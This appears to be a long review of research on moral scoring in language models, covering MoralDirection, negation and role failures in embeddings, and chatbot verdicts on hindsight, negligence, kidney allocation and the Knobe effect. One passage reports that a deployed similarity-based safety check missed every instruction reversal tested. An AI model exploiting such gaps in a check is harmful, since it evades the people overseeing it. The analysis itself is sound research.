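Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students in Darmstadt 117 yes-or-no questions to find out how context affects people's answers. Of the questions, 23 were about bare actions ("Should I kill?"), 82 added some context ("Should I kill time?") and 12 used the verbs "be", "become" and "have". Another 234 people from ten countries answered the same questions online. The table compares some of the results. A human score of −1 means everyone answered no, 0 means an even split and 1 means everyone answered yes.

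| Action | MoralDirection | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Kill time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Help | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Help a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Help old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Have a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Have a gun to kill people | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Have a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Have a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

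Schramowski and colleagues report that context changed the students' answers significantly. Their test is weak because it used the absolute size of each change, which is never negative, so random variation alone would have produced a significant result. The changes in individual answers, such as the drop from 0.7 for helping to −0.7 for helping a thief, are more convincing.

Across all questions, the model's scores correlated strongly with the answers of both groups (r = 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group). This is impressive for a method that used no human ratings. But for many of the questions, the tone of the words suggests the answer. When it doesn't, the model's scores can differ greatly from people's answers. For example, the model scored helping old people much lower than helping in general, while people approved of both.

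The gun questions come closest to testing self-defense. Schramowski and colleagues remark that BERT's score for having a gun is negative in every context they tried. Adding "to defend myself" lowered the score from −0.4 to −0.7, while both human groups became more favorable. BERT may have responded to another word associated with violence rather than to the justification, but this case alone does not show that it made an error. The online participants split evenly on having a gun for self-defense, and the students mostly rejected it, with a score of −0.7, the same as BERT's. The students' score without that reason was −0.9, a difference of only about three people. Owning a gun is also different from using one against an attacker.

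A larger test used 966 pairs of sentences from a set of everyday moral scenarios, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. MoralDirection gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 84.16% of pairs. Some pairs differ in the justification for an action, which makes them relevant to self-defense and coercion. In one pair, the narrator hides either because of a game of hide and seek or because a partner is angry about being cheated on. However, a method that only scored words would also get that pair right, because of "cheated" and "mad".

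Such a method can still be useful for filtering toxic language, since such a filter doesn't need to distinguish an attack from a defense. Schramowski and colleagues used their score to filter the output of GPT-2, an older text generator, during generation. On prompts that invited toxic language, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%.

### Why averaged word vectors fail

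Schramowski and colleagues also tried their approach with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They averaged the vectors of the words in each phrase, and the scores correlated only weakly with people's answers. GloVe's vectors may be worse than BERT's, but averaging fixed vectors also has a limit that better training cannot remove.

Suppose a sentence has n words with vectors w₁ to wₙ. Its score is

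m · (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n = (m · w₁ + … + m · wₙ)/n.

Each word adds the same amount to the total whatever the other words are. In a made-up example, "greeted" has a value of 0.6, "attacked" −0.6, "shot" −0.8 and every other word 0.

| Sentence | Total | Score (total ÷ 7 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Omar greeted Dan, then Dan shot Omar. | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | −0.03 |
| Omar attacked Dan, then Dan shot Omar. | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 | −0.20 |
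| Dan attacked Omar, then Dan shot Omar. | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 | −0.20 |

Dan's unprovoked shooting of a friendly Omar gets the best score of the three. When Omar attacks first, Dan has a possible defense, but the score is worse because the effects of "attacked" and "shot" add up.

Giving the words different values would not solve the problem. A positive value for "attacked" would raise the score of Dan's self-defense, but it would also raise the score of his unprovoked attack in the last sentence. The last two sentences contain the same words, so their averaged vectors are identical, and no classifier given only the average could tell the defender from the aggressor.

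People's judgments involve an interaction here, as they do with belief and outcome. Omar's attack is bad in itself, but it makes Dan's shot easier to justify. A sum of separate word values cannot represent this interaction. Negation poses the same problem. Negating "He stabbed her" should raise its score and negating "He helped her" should lower it, but a fixed value for "not" can only shift both scores in the same direction.

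Researchers still use word-by-word scores. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies one to the short justifications that models give for their answers. For each moral concern, it builds an axis by subtracting the average vector of "vice" words from the average vector of "virtue" words. It then compares every word in the justification with the axis, squares the distance from a baseline and averages the results. Because of the squaring, words like "protect" and "harm" can both raise the score, so it measures how strongly a concern is present. Scoring words separately is reasonable for that purpose, but it could not show whether a justification treats Dan as the attacker or the defender.

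### What contextual embeddings can do

In BERT and later models, a word's vector depends on the words around it. "Shot" can have one vector after "Omar greeted Dan" and another after "Omar attacked Dan". BERT uses the words on both sides, so the vector for "attacked" can also reflect what Dan does next. If "attacked" contributed −0.1 and "shot" contributed 0.1 in the self-defense sentence, that sentence would score 0, slightly better than the unprovoked shooting. The other two sentences could keep their old scores.

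Projecting onto a single direction is therefore not an obstacle in itself. The projection is only a weighted sum, but the model can combine the facts before it produces the vector. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model does so.

BERT scores "kill" at −0.9 and "kill time" at 0.4, which is weak evidence that it combines words. If each word had a fixed value and the phrase score were their average, "time" would need a value of 1.7, and "steal time" and "waste time" would then score as good too. But "kill time" is a common idiom, and BERT could have learned it almost as if it were a single word. Self-defense is harder because it is rarely described in a fixed phrase, so a model has to work out who attacked whom and in what order.

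Context-dependent vectors are not enough on their own, either. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) applied MoralDirection in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. Averaging the word vectors of ordinary BERT-like models produced scores that mostly had little or no correlation with human answers. One multilingual model's correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.10 across the five languages. They rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 after extra training on sentence pairs, which taught the model to produce useful vectors for whole sentences.

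High correlations on short phrases did not carry over to slightly longer sentences. Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles in pairs of languages and, for each comparison, read the 500 subtitle pairs whose scores differed most. The English sentence "Traitors like you!" had a positive score, probably because of "like you". The multilingual model gave "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", a score of 0.65, perhaps because it resembles the English word "gift". It scored "I'll strangle you!" at −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German. These are the worst cases from a large collection, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur, but in many of them one word dominates the score.

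Hämmerl and colleagues also found problems with negation when they scored statements from a questionnaire about moral values. They expected trouble, so they removed "not" and "never" from the statements and reversed the scores by hand. For example, "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "It can be right to kill a human being". Other statements still got the opposite of the expected score, often because they condemned something bad. A sentence that calls hurting an animal one of the worst things a person could do expresses a widely shared moral view, but its words are nearly all negative. Even "It is better to do good than to do bad" received scores from −0.55 to slightly above zero. Schramowski and colleagues had also noticed that BERT sometimes mishandled negation.

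### Negation and roles in newer embedding models

Newer embedding models handle negation better but still have difficulty with it. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences such as "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with their own negation. On average, eight recent models placed the sentence closer to the paraphrase in 77% of cases. In a harder test that combined negation with antonyms, they picked the correct paraphrase out of three options 59% of the time, against 33% by chance.

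Cao then gave more weight to the dimensions of the vectors that respond to negation, without changing the models. With only 200 training examples, accuracy on the harder test rose to 74%. Three embedding models built from large language models improved from 65% to 77%. So the vectors contained more information about negation than their overall similarity showed. A moral direction is also a weighting of dimensions, so it could in principle use this information. But none of the 64 verbs behind MoralDirection are negated, so the analysis had no examples from which to learn how to weight negation.

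*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a deployed safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was still 0.96.

Frias attributes much of this failure to word overlap. People can usually reverse an instruction by changing one word, but they change most of the words when they paraphrase it. A measure that mostly tracks shared words will therefore score reversals as more similar to the original than paraphrases. Frias built a fairer test in which paraphrases and reversals shared equally many words with the original. The two best of nine model configurations scored the paraphrase as more similar 79 to 90% of the time, while the configuration used in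 the safety check stayed near chance. These figures are rough because the test had only ten sentence pairs in each condition.

"He knew Omar was behind him" and "He did not know Omar was behind him" are a minimal pair about intent. They share most of their words, so their embeddings will probably be close together, but their moral scores can still differ. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28 apart. Their scores can differ by anything from 0, if that difference is perpendicular to the moral direction, to 0.28, if it lies entirely along it. Similarity tests can show that a model responds weakly to a fact, but finding out whether the fact affects the moral score requires testing the score directly.

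To judge self-defense, a model also has to represent who attacked whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that meant the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the hidden states for the original were more similar to those for the reversed version than to those for the passive one. The 120 people who rated the same kinds of pairs found the passive version more similar.

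Denning and colleagues then trained classifiers to find information about roles anywhere in the hidden states, and found little. But some of BERT's attention heads reliably distinguished the roles. This suggests that BERT identifies who did what, but that this information only weakly affects its sentence vectors. A moral score computed from such vectors could fail to distinguish Dan from Omar, much as a score computed from an average of word vectors does. The largest of the four models had 8 billion parameters and none had been trained to follow instructions, so current chatbots may do better.

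### From one direction to several

Later researchers studied models larger than BERT and looked for more specific directions than a single moral one. Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, looked for fairness in embeddings from GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. Each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers. Fitz built a fairness dimension from five pairs of opposed phrases, such as "it was beneficial" and "it was harmful", by subtracting the negative phrase's embedding from the positive one's in each pair and adding up the differences.

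Fitz then divided the range of fairness scores into overlapping intervals, grouped similar sentences within each interval and linked groups that shared sentences. The resulting map had a fair part and an unfair part, joined only by one cluster of ambiguous sentences. Fitz concludes that the model had developed a moral dimension. However, the method partly guarantees that very fair and very unfair sentences end up apart, because groups from distant intervals cannot share sentences. People's own labels followed the same division, which is better evidence for Fitz's conclusion.

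The phrases used to build Fitz's dimension may also cause it to score accidents wrongly. Its negative poles include harm and sadness, which can both result from bad luck. A sentence about a child who falls off a swing might therefore score as unfair, although nobody treated the child unfairly. Fitz did not test negation, intent or circumstances, so how often this happens is unknown.

Yu and colleagues used the same kind of projection to compare language models' hidden states with human labels for the moral concern each Reddit post is about. A post that defends a punch and one that condemns it could both be labelled "care", so a good match with the labels would not show that the model distinguishes defending the punch from condemning it.

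Directions for different moral concerns are quite distinct. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.23 to 0.27 between six of them, or an angle of about 75 degrees, in the layers where the estimates were stable. If all six represented the same scale from bad to good, their similarities would be near 1. The similarities were all positive, so the directions have something in common. The paper interprets this overlap as a general signal that something moral is at stake, although emotional tone could also produce it.

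A single number on a line also cannot represent both that Dan's coerced punch was wrong and that he deserves less blame for it. Later studies avoid this problem by training separate probes for factors such as intention and coercion. However, directions found this way can depend on cue words, and Liga and colleagues found that including "morally" in the prompt affects some of their results.

### Accidents, self-defense and consent

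The evidence on negation is the most direct, since Hämmerl and colleagues scored moral statements and found clear failures. The embedding tests from 2025 and 2026 cover better models but measure similarity rather than moral scores. None of these studies directly tests whether a moral score changes correctly when a harm is accidental or the victim consented. The context phrases that Schramowski and colleagues used don't include accidents or consent. The only item on self-defense is the question about the gun, which mentions neither an attack nor a response.

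A direct test would be easy to run. It could use four sentences, in which Omar either greets or attacks Dan and Dan then either thanks or shoots him. If s stands for the moral score, the quantity of interest is

[s(attacked, shot) − s(greeted, shot)] − [s(attacked, thanked) − s(greeted, thanked)].

For averaged word vectors the result is exactly zero, because replacing "greeted" with "attacked" always changes the score by the same amount. The result should be positive if the model represents Omar's attack as a justification for the shot. Swapping the names in the first half of each sentence would then test whether the model represents who attacked whom, since Dan should lose his justification if he attacked first. Similar sets could vary whether Dan knew that Omar was behind him, or whether the two had agreed to box. Each set would need many wordings, because a few odd verbs could otherwise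 determine the result.

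## Accidents, attempts and bad luck in model verdicts

Chatbots can state a moral verdict directly, so researchers can give them the same vignettes they give people and compare the answers. If a model blames Peter, the drunk driver who hit a girl, more than Hal, who hit a tree, its verdict depends partly on luck. If it finds nothing to condemn in Grace's failed attempt to poison her friend, it is judging only by the outcome.

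### One outcome at a time

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments from moral and legal psychology on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2. Two were about hindsight, and the others covered side effects, deception, moral values, rule-breaking, consent and causation. For most experiments, the researchers requested 100 responses from each model, starting afresh each time and asking for numbers without explanations. All four models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots, but they are useful as a baseline and illustrate some problems in comparing models with people.

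Both hindsight experiments come from earlier work by Kneer and Skoczeń. In the first, participants read a story in which something might go wrong and estimate how likely that is. They then learn whether it did go wrong and answer six questions: how likely the bad outcome was, how much reason the agent had to expect it, whether the agent was reckless, whether the agent was negligent, how much blame the agent deserves, and how much punishment.

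People who learned of a bad outcome gave higher answers to every question except the one about recklessness. The largest of these effects was a *Cohen's d* of 0.83, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all six effects were significant and ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. These models gave different estimates of how likely the harm had been, even though their earlier estimates were visible in the conversation. Gemini Pro showed significant effects only on the two questions about likelihood (3.00 and 2.70).

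Gemini's results are hard to trust because only 28 of its 100 responses were usable. The others contained too many numbers, too few or none. GPT-4 gave 99 valid responses, Claude 2.1 gave 77 and Llama 2 gave 54. Llama 2's answers also differed between the two groups before the outcome was revealed (d = 0.60), when both groups had received the same text. That difference must be due to chance or to which responses were excluded as invalid, and either could also have affected its later answers.

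### How uniform answers inflate an effect

Part of the gap between 0.83 and 5.97 arises because Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a bad outcome raises average blame from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale, both for people and for a model. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.6, d is 1/1.6, or about 0.6. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, with a standard deviation of 0.2, d is 1/0.2, or 5.

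In the first hindsight experiment, the average standard deviation was 1.62 for people and 0.88 for models. With those averages, a shift of the same size would give a model a d about 1.8 times as large, so the largest human effect would become roughly 1.5. That is close to the smallest significant effect for the three models with more valid responses, but far below the largest. Almeida and colleagues also compared the raw shifts, which differed between people and models on all six questions. So the models probably did respond more strongly to the outcome, though not seven times more strongly. Gemini's unusual answers may also have contributed to those differences.

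The spread also means something different for a model. Among people, it reflects disagreement between individuals, but repeated runs of one model differ because the program picks its words partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness. Almeida and colleagues chose each model's temperature after a few trials. Lower temperatures would have made the answers more uniform and raised d, even if the average answers had stayed the same. The shift in points is therefore the fairer comparison.

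Correlations have the opposite weakness, because they can be high even when a model's ratings shift by a different amount than people's. GPT-4's average answers in this experiment correlated with people's at 0.84, but a model whose ratings always moved twice as far as people's could reach a perfect 1. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two OpenAI models predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings of 940 people but were clearly off in 52 of the situations.

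### Both outcomes together

In the second hindsight experiment, participants read both versions of the story before answering, so they could see that the two agents differed only in luck. The effect on people's answers shrank. It stayed sizable for blame and punishment but was at most 0.26 for the other four questions.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern more clearly. It assigned more blame and punishment to the unlucky agent, even though the outcome had no significant effect on its ratings of likelihood, recklessness or negligence. It put the chance of harm at 50% for both versions in all 99 valid runs. Gemini Pro showed no significant effect on any question, but it gave only 27 valid responses. The outcome's effects on Llama 2's answers were mostly larger when it saw both outcomes.

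Claude 2.1 combined the two patterns. The table shows its effect sizes in each format.

| Question | One outcome per run | Both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Seeing both outcomes reduced the effects on the questions about the agent's conduct and increased those on blame and punishment. Either larger shifts in Claude's ratings or more uniform answers could explain the increase.

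GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 appear to have learned a version of the human distinction between wrongness and punishment, but the side-by-side format makes the evidence ambiguous. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, warns that a model shown two scenarios together may infer that the researcher expects different answers, or may adjust its answers to look consistent. The first tendency could explain Llama 2's larger effects, and the second why GPT-4 rated the two agents as equally negligent.

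### Careless agents

Arbel avoided this problem by presenting every vignette in a separate conversation. The vignettes describe four accidents in which someone skipped a precaution. The experiment varies whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution, and whether it is cheap or expensive. Respondents say whether the person was negligent and how confident they are, and these two answers together give a score on a 21-point scale. The human answers come from an earlier experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger.

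The study tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered in the role of 99 invented people, with details such as age, income and politics, and then again without a role. After some repairs to the format, 99.7% of the answers were usable, so the problem of unusable answers had nearly disappeared since 2023.

| Respondents | Rise in negligence score when the precaution is common | Rise when it is cheap |
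|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Models playing a role | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models without a role | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Legal textbooks often define negligence by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Jaeger's participants cared much more about what other people do than about cost, which had an effect on their answers too small to distinguish from zero. When playing a role, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to common practice than to cost. This is some evidence that the models learned how people talk about carelessness and weren't just reciting legal doctrine.

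The models again reacted more strongly than people did. This comparison is in points, so Cohen's d cannot explain the difference. Uniform answers from the models could still partly explain it, because the score depends on a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose 40% of people call the person negligent when the precaution is rare and 70% do when it is common. Their average score rises moderately. A model that leans the same way but always gives its most likely answer would switch from "not negligent" every time to "negligent" every time, so its average would rise much more.

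Arbel offers two explanations for the larger effect of cost on the models. The models may have absorbed the textbook view, or people may also care about cost, but too weakly for Jaeger's experiment to detect. The second is unlikely to be enough by itself, because the 95% confidence interval for the human effect ends at 2.56 points, well below the models' 4.41.

All of these vignettes are about accidents, and the models' verdicts depended on what the agent should have done, as people's do. The models therefore did not treat every accident as blameless. But Arbel did not vary how badly each accident ended, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the outcome effects found in 2023 persist in newer models.

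### What the agent knew

Medical vignettes provide more recent evidence about the agent's knowledge. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 19 configurations.

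In the main vignettes, two patients need a kidney and only one is available. The patient who goes without will probably die within a year. Unlike Patient A, Patient B has smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs, which can damage the kidneys. Patient B has since stopped, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant.

Hosseini and colleagues varied what the patients knew when they chose whether to smoke, drink or take drugs. In one version, the patients knew about the risk to their kidneys. In another, they did not know but could easily have found out, and most people around them knew. In a third, they had no easy way to find out, and most people around them did not know either. These versions correspond roughly to knowing risk-taking, negligence and blameless ignorance.

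The models rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column gives the largest difference between any two of the three versions in the human data from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

| Statement | Models, patient knew | Models, patient could not easily have known | Largest difference among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by B's behavior would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.14 |
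| B was responsible for the behavior | 6.38 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| It is B's own fault if A gets the kidney | 3.82 | 1.45 | 0.61 |

Models assigned much less responsibility to people who acted in ignorance, but only when the ignorance was hard to avoid. They made little distinction between a patient who knew the risk and one who could easily have found out. They were about as lenient toward a patient who had received false reassurance as toward one with no access to the facts, and it hardly mattered whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI system.

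The models therefore seem to distinguish negligent ignorance from blameless ignorance. But the version with easy access also mentions that most people in the community knew about the risk. Arbel's results suggest that models respond strongly to what other people do, so they may have reacted to the community's knowledge as much as to the patient's opportunity to learn.

People's answers barely changed, which is surprising because an agent's beliefs explained half of the variation in blame in Cushman's experiments. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models give more weight than people do to the principle of informed consent. Participants may instead have disbelieved the story. Someone who thinks everybody knows smoking is unhealthy may ignore a sentence saying that Patient B had no way to learn about one particular risk.

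In the second row of the table, the models' ratings of responsibility for smoking fell by 2.5 points when the smoker did not know about kidney damage, while people's ratings stayed the same. Not knowing makes the kidney failure less foreseeable, but it does not make the smoking less voluntary. This also suggests that the models' answers are not simply a more careful version of people's. The models may have taken "responsible" to mean "blameworthy", although, as Yu and colleagues note, mitigating facts can reduce blame while responsibility remains.

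Neither the hindsight experiments nor the kidney vignettes include a failed attempt, where the effects of outcome and knowledge would conflict. The outcome effects found in 2023 suggest that a model would judge Grace leniently when her friend survives, but the strong effect of knowledge found in 2026 suggests that it would condemn her, because she believed the powder was poison. Researchers would need to give the same models all four versions of her story to find out which effect is stronger.

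### The judgment-consequence gap

The title of Hosseini and colleagues' paper refers to a mismatch between how models judge patients and how they allocate kidneys. In a separate set of vignettes, Patient A is chosen for a transplant because of Patient B's behavior. Respondents rate how responsible B is for the behavior, the organ failure and missing out on the transplant.

| Patient B's responsibility (1 to 5) | People | Models with extended reasoning | Models without it |
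|---|---|---|---|
| For the behavior | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| For the organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| For missing the transplant | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Models' ratings were very close to people's, especially for models with extended reasoning. Patient B's quitting after the diagnosis hardly changed how responsible models and people held the patient for the behavior, but it reduced ratings of responsibility for missing the transplant by 0.89 points among models and 0.79 among people.

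Models and people differed, however, when they had to choose who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest preferred to decide at random. The models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. They also rated it unfair to decide by Patient B's behavior, averaging 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

These averages include the versions in which Patient B could not have known the risk, where the models assigned little responsibility and there was no reason to favor Patient A. The gap is clearest in the versions where Patient B did know. There, the models rated responsibility at 6.38 for the behavior and 5.07 for the kidney failure, close to people's overall averages of 5.95 and 5.17, but gave the kidney to Patient A in only 24.2% of trials. They also rated fault lower than people did, at 3.82 against 4.84, so some of the disagreement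 was in their judgments as well as in their choice of patient.

A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A. GPT-5.4-mini's choices were the most similar to people's, but it picked Patient B in about a fifth of trials. The format also mattered. The share of random choices fell to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation, which is still about twice the share among people.

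Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models are applying a principle, not failing to connect the two questions. They examined written reasoning from five configurations. In 279 trials, the model rated the patient as highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these, the reasoning described the patient as responsible and then gave fairness as a reason to disregard this.

That shows the models registered the responsibility, but not necessarily that fairness drove the choice. The two GPT configurations supplied explanations written for the reader, because OpenAI does not reveal the model's private reasoning. A keyword search sorted the texts, and almost any defense of a random draw is likely to include words about fairness.

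Hosseini and colleagues also say that extended reasoning widens the gap. It raised ratings of responsibility by 0.36 points for the organ failure and 0.56 for missing the transplant, but the evidence on allocation is weaker. The share of random choices rose from 81.5% to 88%, mostly because of two of the seven model families. The other five chose Patient A in at most 5% of trials with or without extended reasoning, so they had little room to change.

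The models may also have chosen a random draw because companies train chatbots to avoid answers that people might find discriminatory, and a random draw is a safe choice. Hosseini and colleagues reply that the models also called the alternative unfair, which goes beyond avoiding the question. But training against discrimination could easily produce both the random choices and the unfairness ratings.

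In the hindsight experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 readily assigned more punishment after a bad outcome. This is evidence against reading the gap as a version of the human split between wrongness and punishment, with models willing to judge but unwilling to punish. Denying someone a kidney is also different from punishing them. Punishment responds to a wrong done to someone else, while Patient B mainly harmed themselves and would die without the kidney. A model could, without contradiction, favor prison for a reckless driver and a random draw for a former smoker. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist in a legal setting, where responsibility normally carries a penalty.

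### Error or improvement

If a model's verdicts follow an agent's knowledge and intentions more strictly than people's verdicts do, the difference is scored as a mistake when human answers are the standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments. That standard is reasonable only if the human judgments are good.

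There is reason to think that outcome effects are errors. The law requires courts to judge negligence by what the defendant knew before the injury, but as Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) point out, courts always do this afterward, when hindsight can bias them. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which even professional judges showed this bias in a criminal case.

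On this view, a model that ignored luck would be better than a typical judge or juror. Almeida and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems could give systematically more moral answers than people do, in which case the danger would be training them to meet our lower standards. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) likewise suggests holding models to a more objective standard when they infer intentions, so that a bad outcome does not bias those inferences.

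Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, takes the opposing view that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Suppose a quarter of drivers are careless, and careless drivers crash on 4% of trips while careful ones crash on 1%. Among drivers who have just crashed, the careless share is (0.25 × 0.04)/(0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.01), or about 57%. Someone who hears only that a driver crashed should therefore raise their estimate that the driver is careless from 25% to about 57%. Nobes and colleagues think people make this kind of inference.

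Which view is right depends on how fully the story describes the driving. If it doesn't say how careful the driver was, the crash is evidence of carelessness that a model shouldn't ignore, but the crash adds nothing if the driving is fully described. GPT-4's equal ratings of negligence for the two agents are correct on either view, because the text it was given showed that both had done the same thing. Claude 2.1's effect of 5.97 on the question about the agent's reason to expect harm is harder to defend. A bad outcome may show that a risk was greater than it seemed, but it isn't evidence of what the agent had reason to expect beforehand unless the story is vague about what the agent could see.

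Whether luck should affect punishment is more contested. A person can consistently hold that luck does not affect how wrong an act is but should affect how it is punished, and many legal systems punish a completed crime more severely than a failed attempt. A model's recommendation of the same sentence for Hal and Peter would therefore favor one side of this dispute.

A strict verdict can also leave out things that experienced people consider relevant. *Judge AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o decided an appeal in a simulated war crimes case. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students had responded the same way, while 31 US federal judges had done the opposite. Changing the prompt did not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Whether this strictness is a virtue depends on whether sympathy is a bias or a sign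 of mitigating facts that the rules leave out.

The kidney vignettes raise the same question about fairness. Hosseini and colleagues decline to say who is right, since ethicists disagree about whether past behavior should affect who gets treatment. They warn that a doctor who sees a model assess a patient's responsibility much as the doctor would may assume that the model's recommendation rests on the same values.

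The right standard also depends on what the model is for. Arbel wants to use models to estimate how ordinary people would judge a case, for example to give people who can't afford a mock jury a rough idea of how jurors would react. A model used this way should reproduce people's outcome effects at their real size, even if those effects are mistakes, but a model that advises a judge on negligence should not.

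## When harm changes what counts as intentional

Whether people call an act intentional can depend on how bad its effects are. In the path model, however, people judge intention before they assign blame. They first decide whether Dan hit Omar intentionally, and then how much blame he deserves.

### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

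Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the help said that he helped it intentionally, although he foresaw the side effect and was indifferent to it in both versions. Knobe found the same pattern when he asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill, knowing that this will move them into or out of the enemy's line of fire. 77% said that the lieutenant intentionally moved them into the line of fire, but only 30% said that he intentionally moved them out of it. The tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad but not when it is good is known as the *side-effect effect*, or the Knobe effect.

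*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) found an even wider gap in a much larger sample. A random sample of 2,295 people in Germany read a shortened version of the story, and 90.5% called the harm intentional, while only 7.5% called the benefit intentional. The gap was narrower among first-generation immigrants and wider among managers. *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* (Rasouli Manesh) found no significant difference in an Iranian sample, so the gap may not exist everywhere.

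Knobe's participants also gave the chairman and the lieutenant a lot of blame for the bad side effects (4.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for the good ones (1.4). The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (r = 0.53). Knobe suggests that the difference between blame and praise may produce the difference in judgments of intention. If so, harm can raise blame both directly and by making the act look intentional, so intention is no longer an independent input to the verdict. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015) points out that this could make legal reasoning circular, because the horror of a crime could lead people to see it as intentional and so to support a more serious charge.

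Research on language models has the same problem. If a model's ratings of intention and blame rise together across many stories, the model could be basing blame on intention, or both ratings could simply depend on how bad the outcome was. Varying what the story says about the agent's desires and beliefs, as Cushman did with Jenny, is safer than relying on anyone's rating of how intentional the act was.

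### Four chatbots and one story

Almeida and colleagues gave the chairman story to the four chatbots from their hindsight experiments. Every valid answer from GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 was that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and helped it unintentionally. Llama 2's answers leaned the same way but varied.

*Cramér's V* measures how closely the answers follow the version of the story, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). It was 1.00 for the three uniform models and 0.39 for Llama 2. Calculated from published test results, it was about 0.59 for Knobe's park visitors and 0.83 for the German sample. The effect was therefore stronger in the three uniform models than in either human sample, and weaker in Llama 2.

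The uniform answers show a strong preference. A model with only a slight preference for "yes" would sometimes have answered "no", especially GPT-4, whose temperature the researchers had raised above the default to get more varied answers. But a hundred runs on one story can't show whether the preference extends to other stories. The models may also have learned the expected answers from philosophy papers, since the story had been in print for twenty years, usually alongside its results.

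The blame and praise ratings are some evidence against the idea that models call the harm intentional because they blame the chairman for it. Claude 2.1's ratings differed much less between the two versions than people's or the other models' did, yet its answers about intention split perfectly by version. Llama 2 gave more blame and more praise than people did, but its answers about intention differed the least between versions. With only four models, this could be a coincidence.

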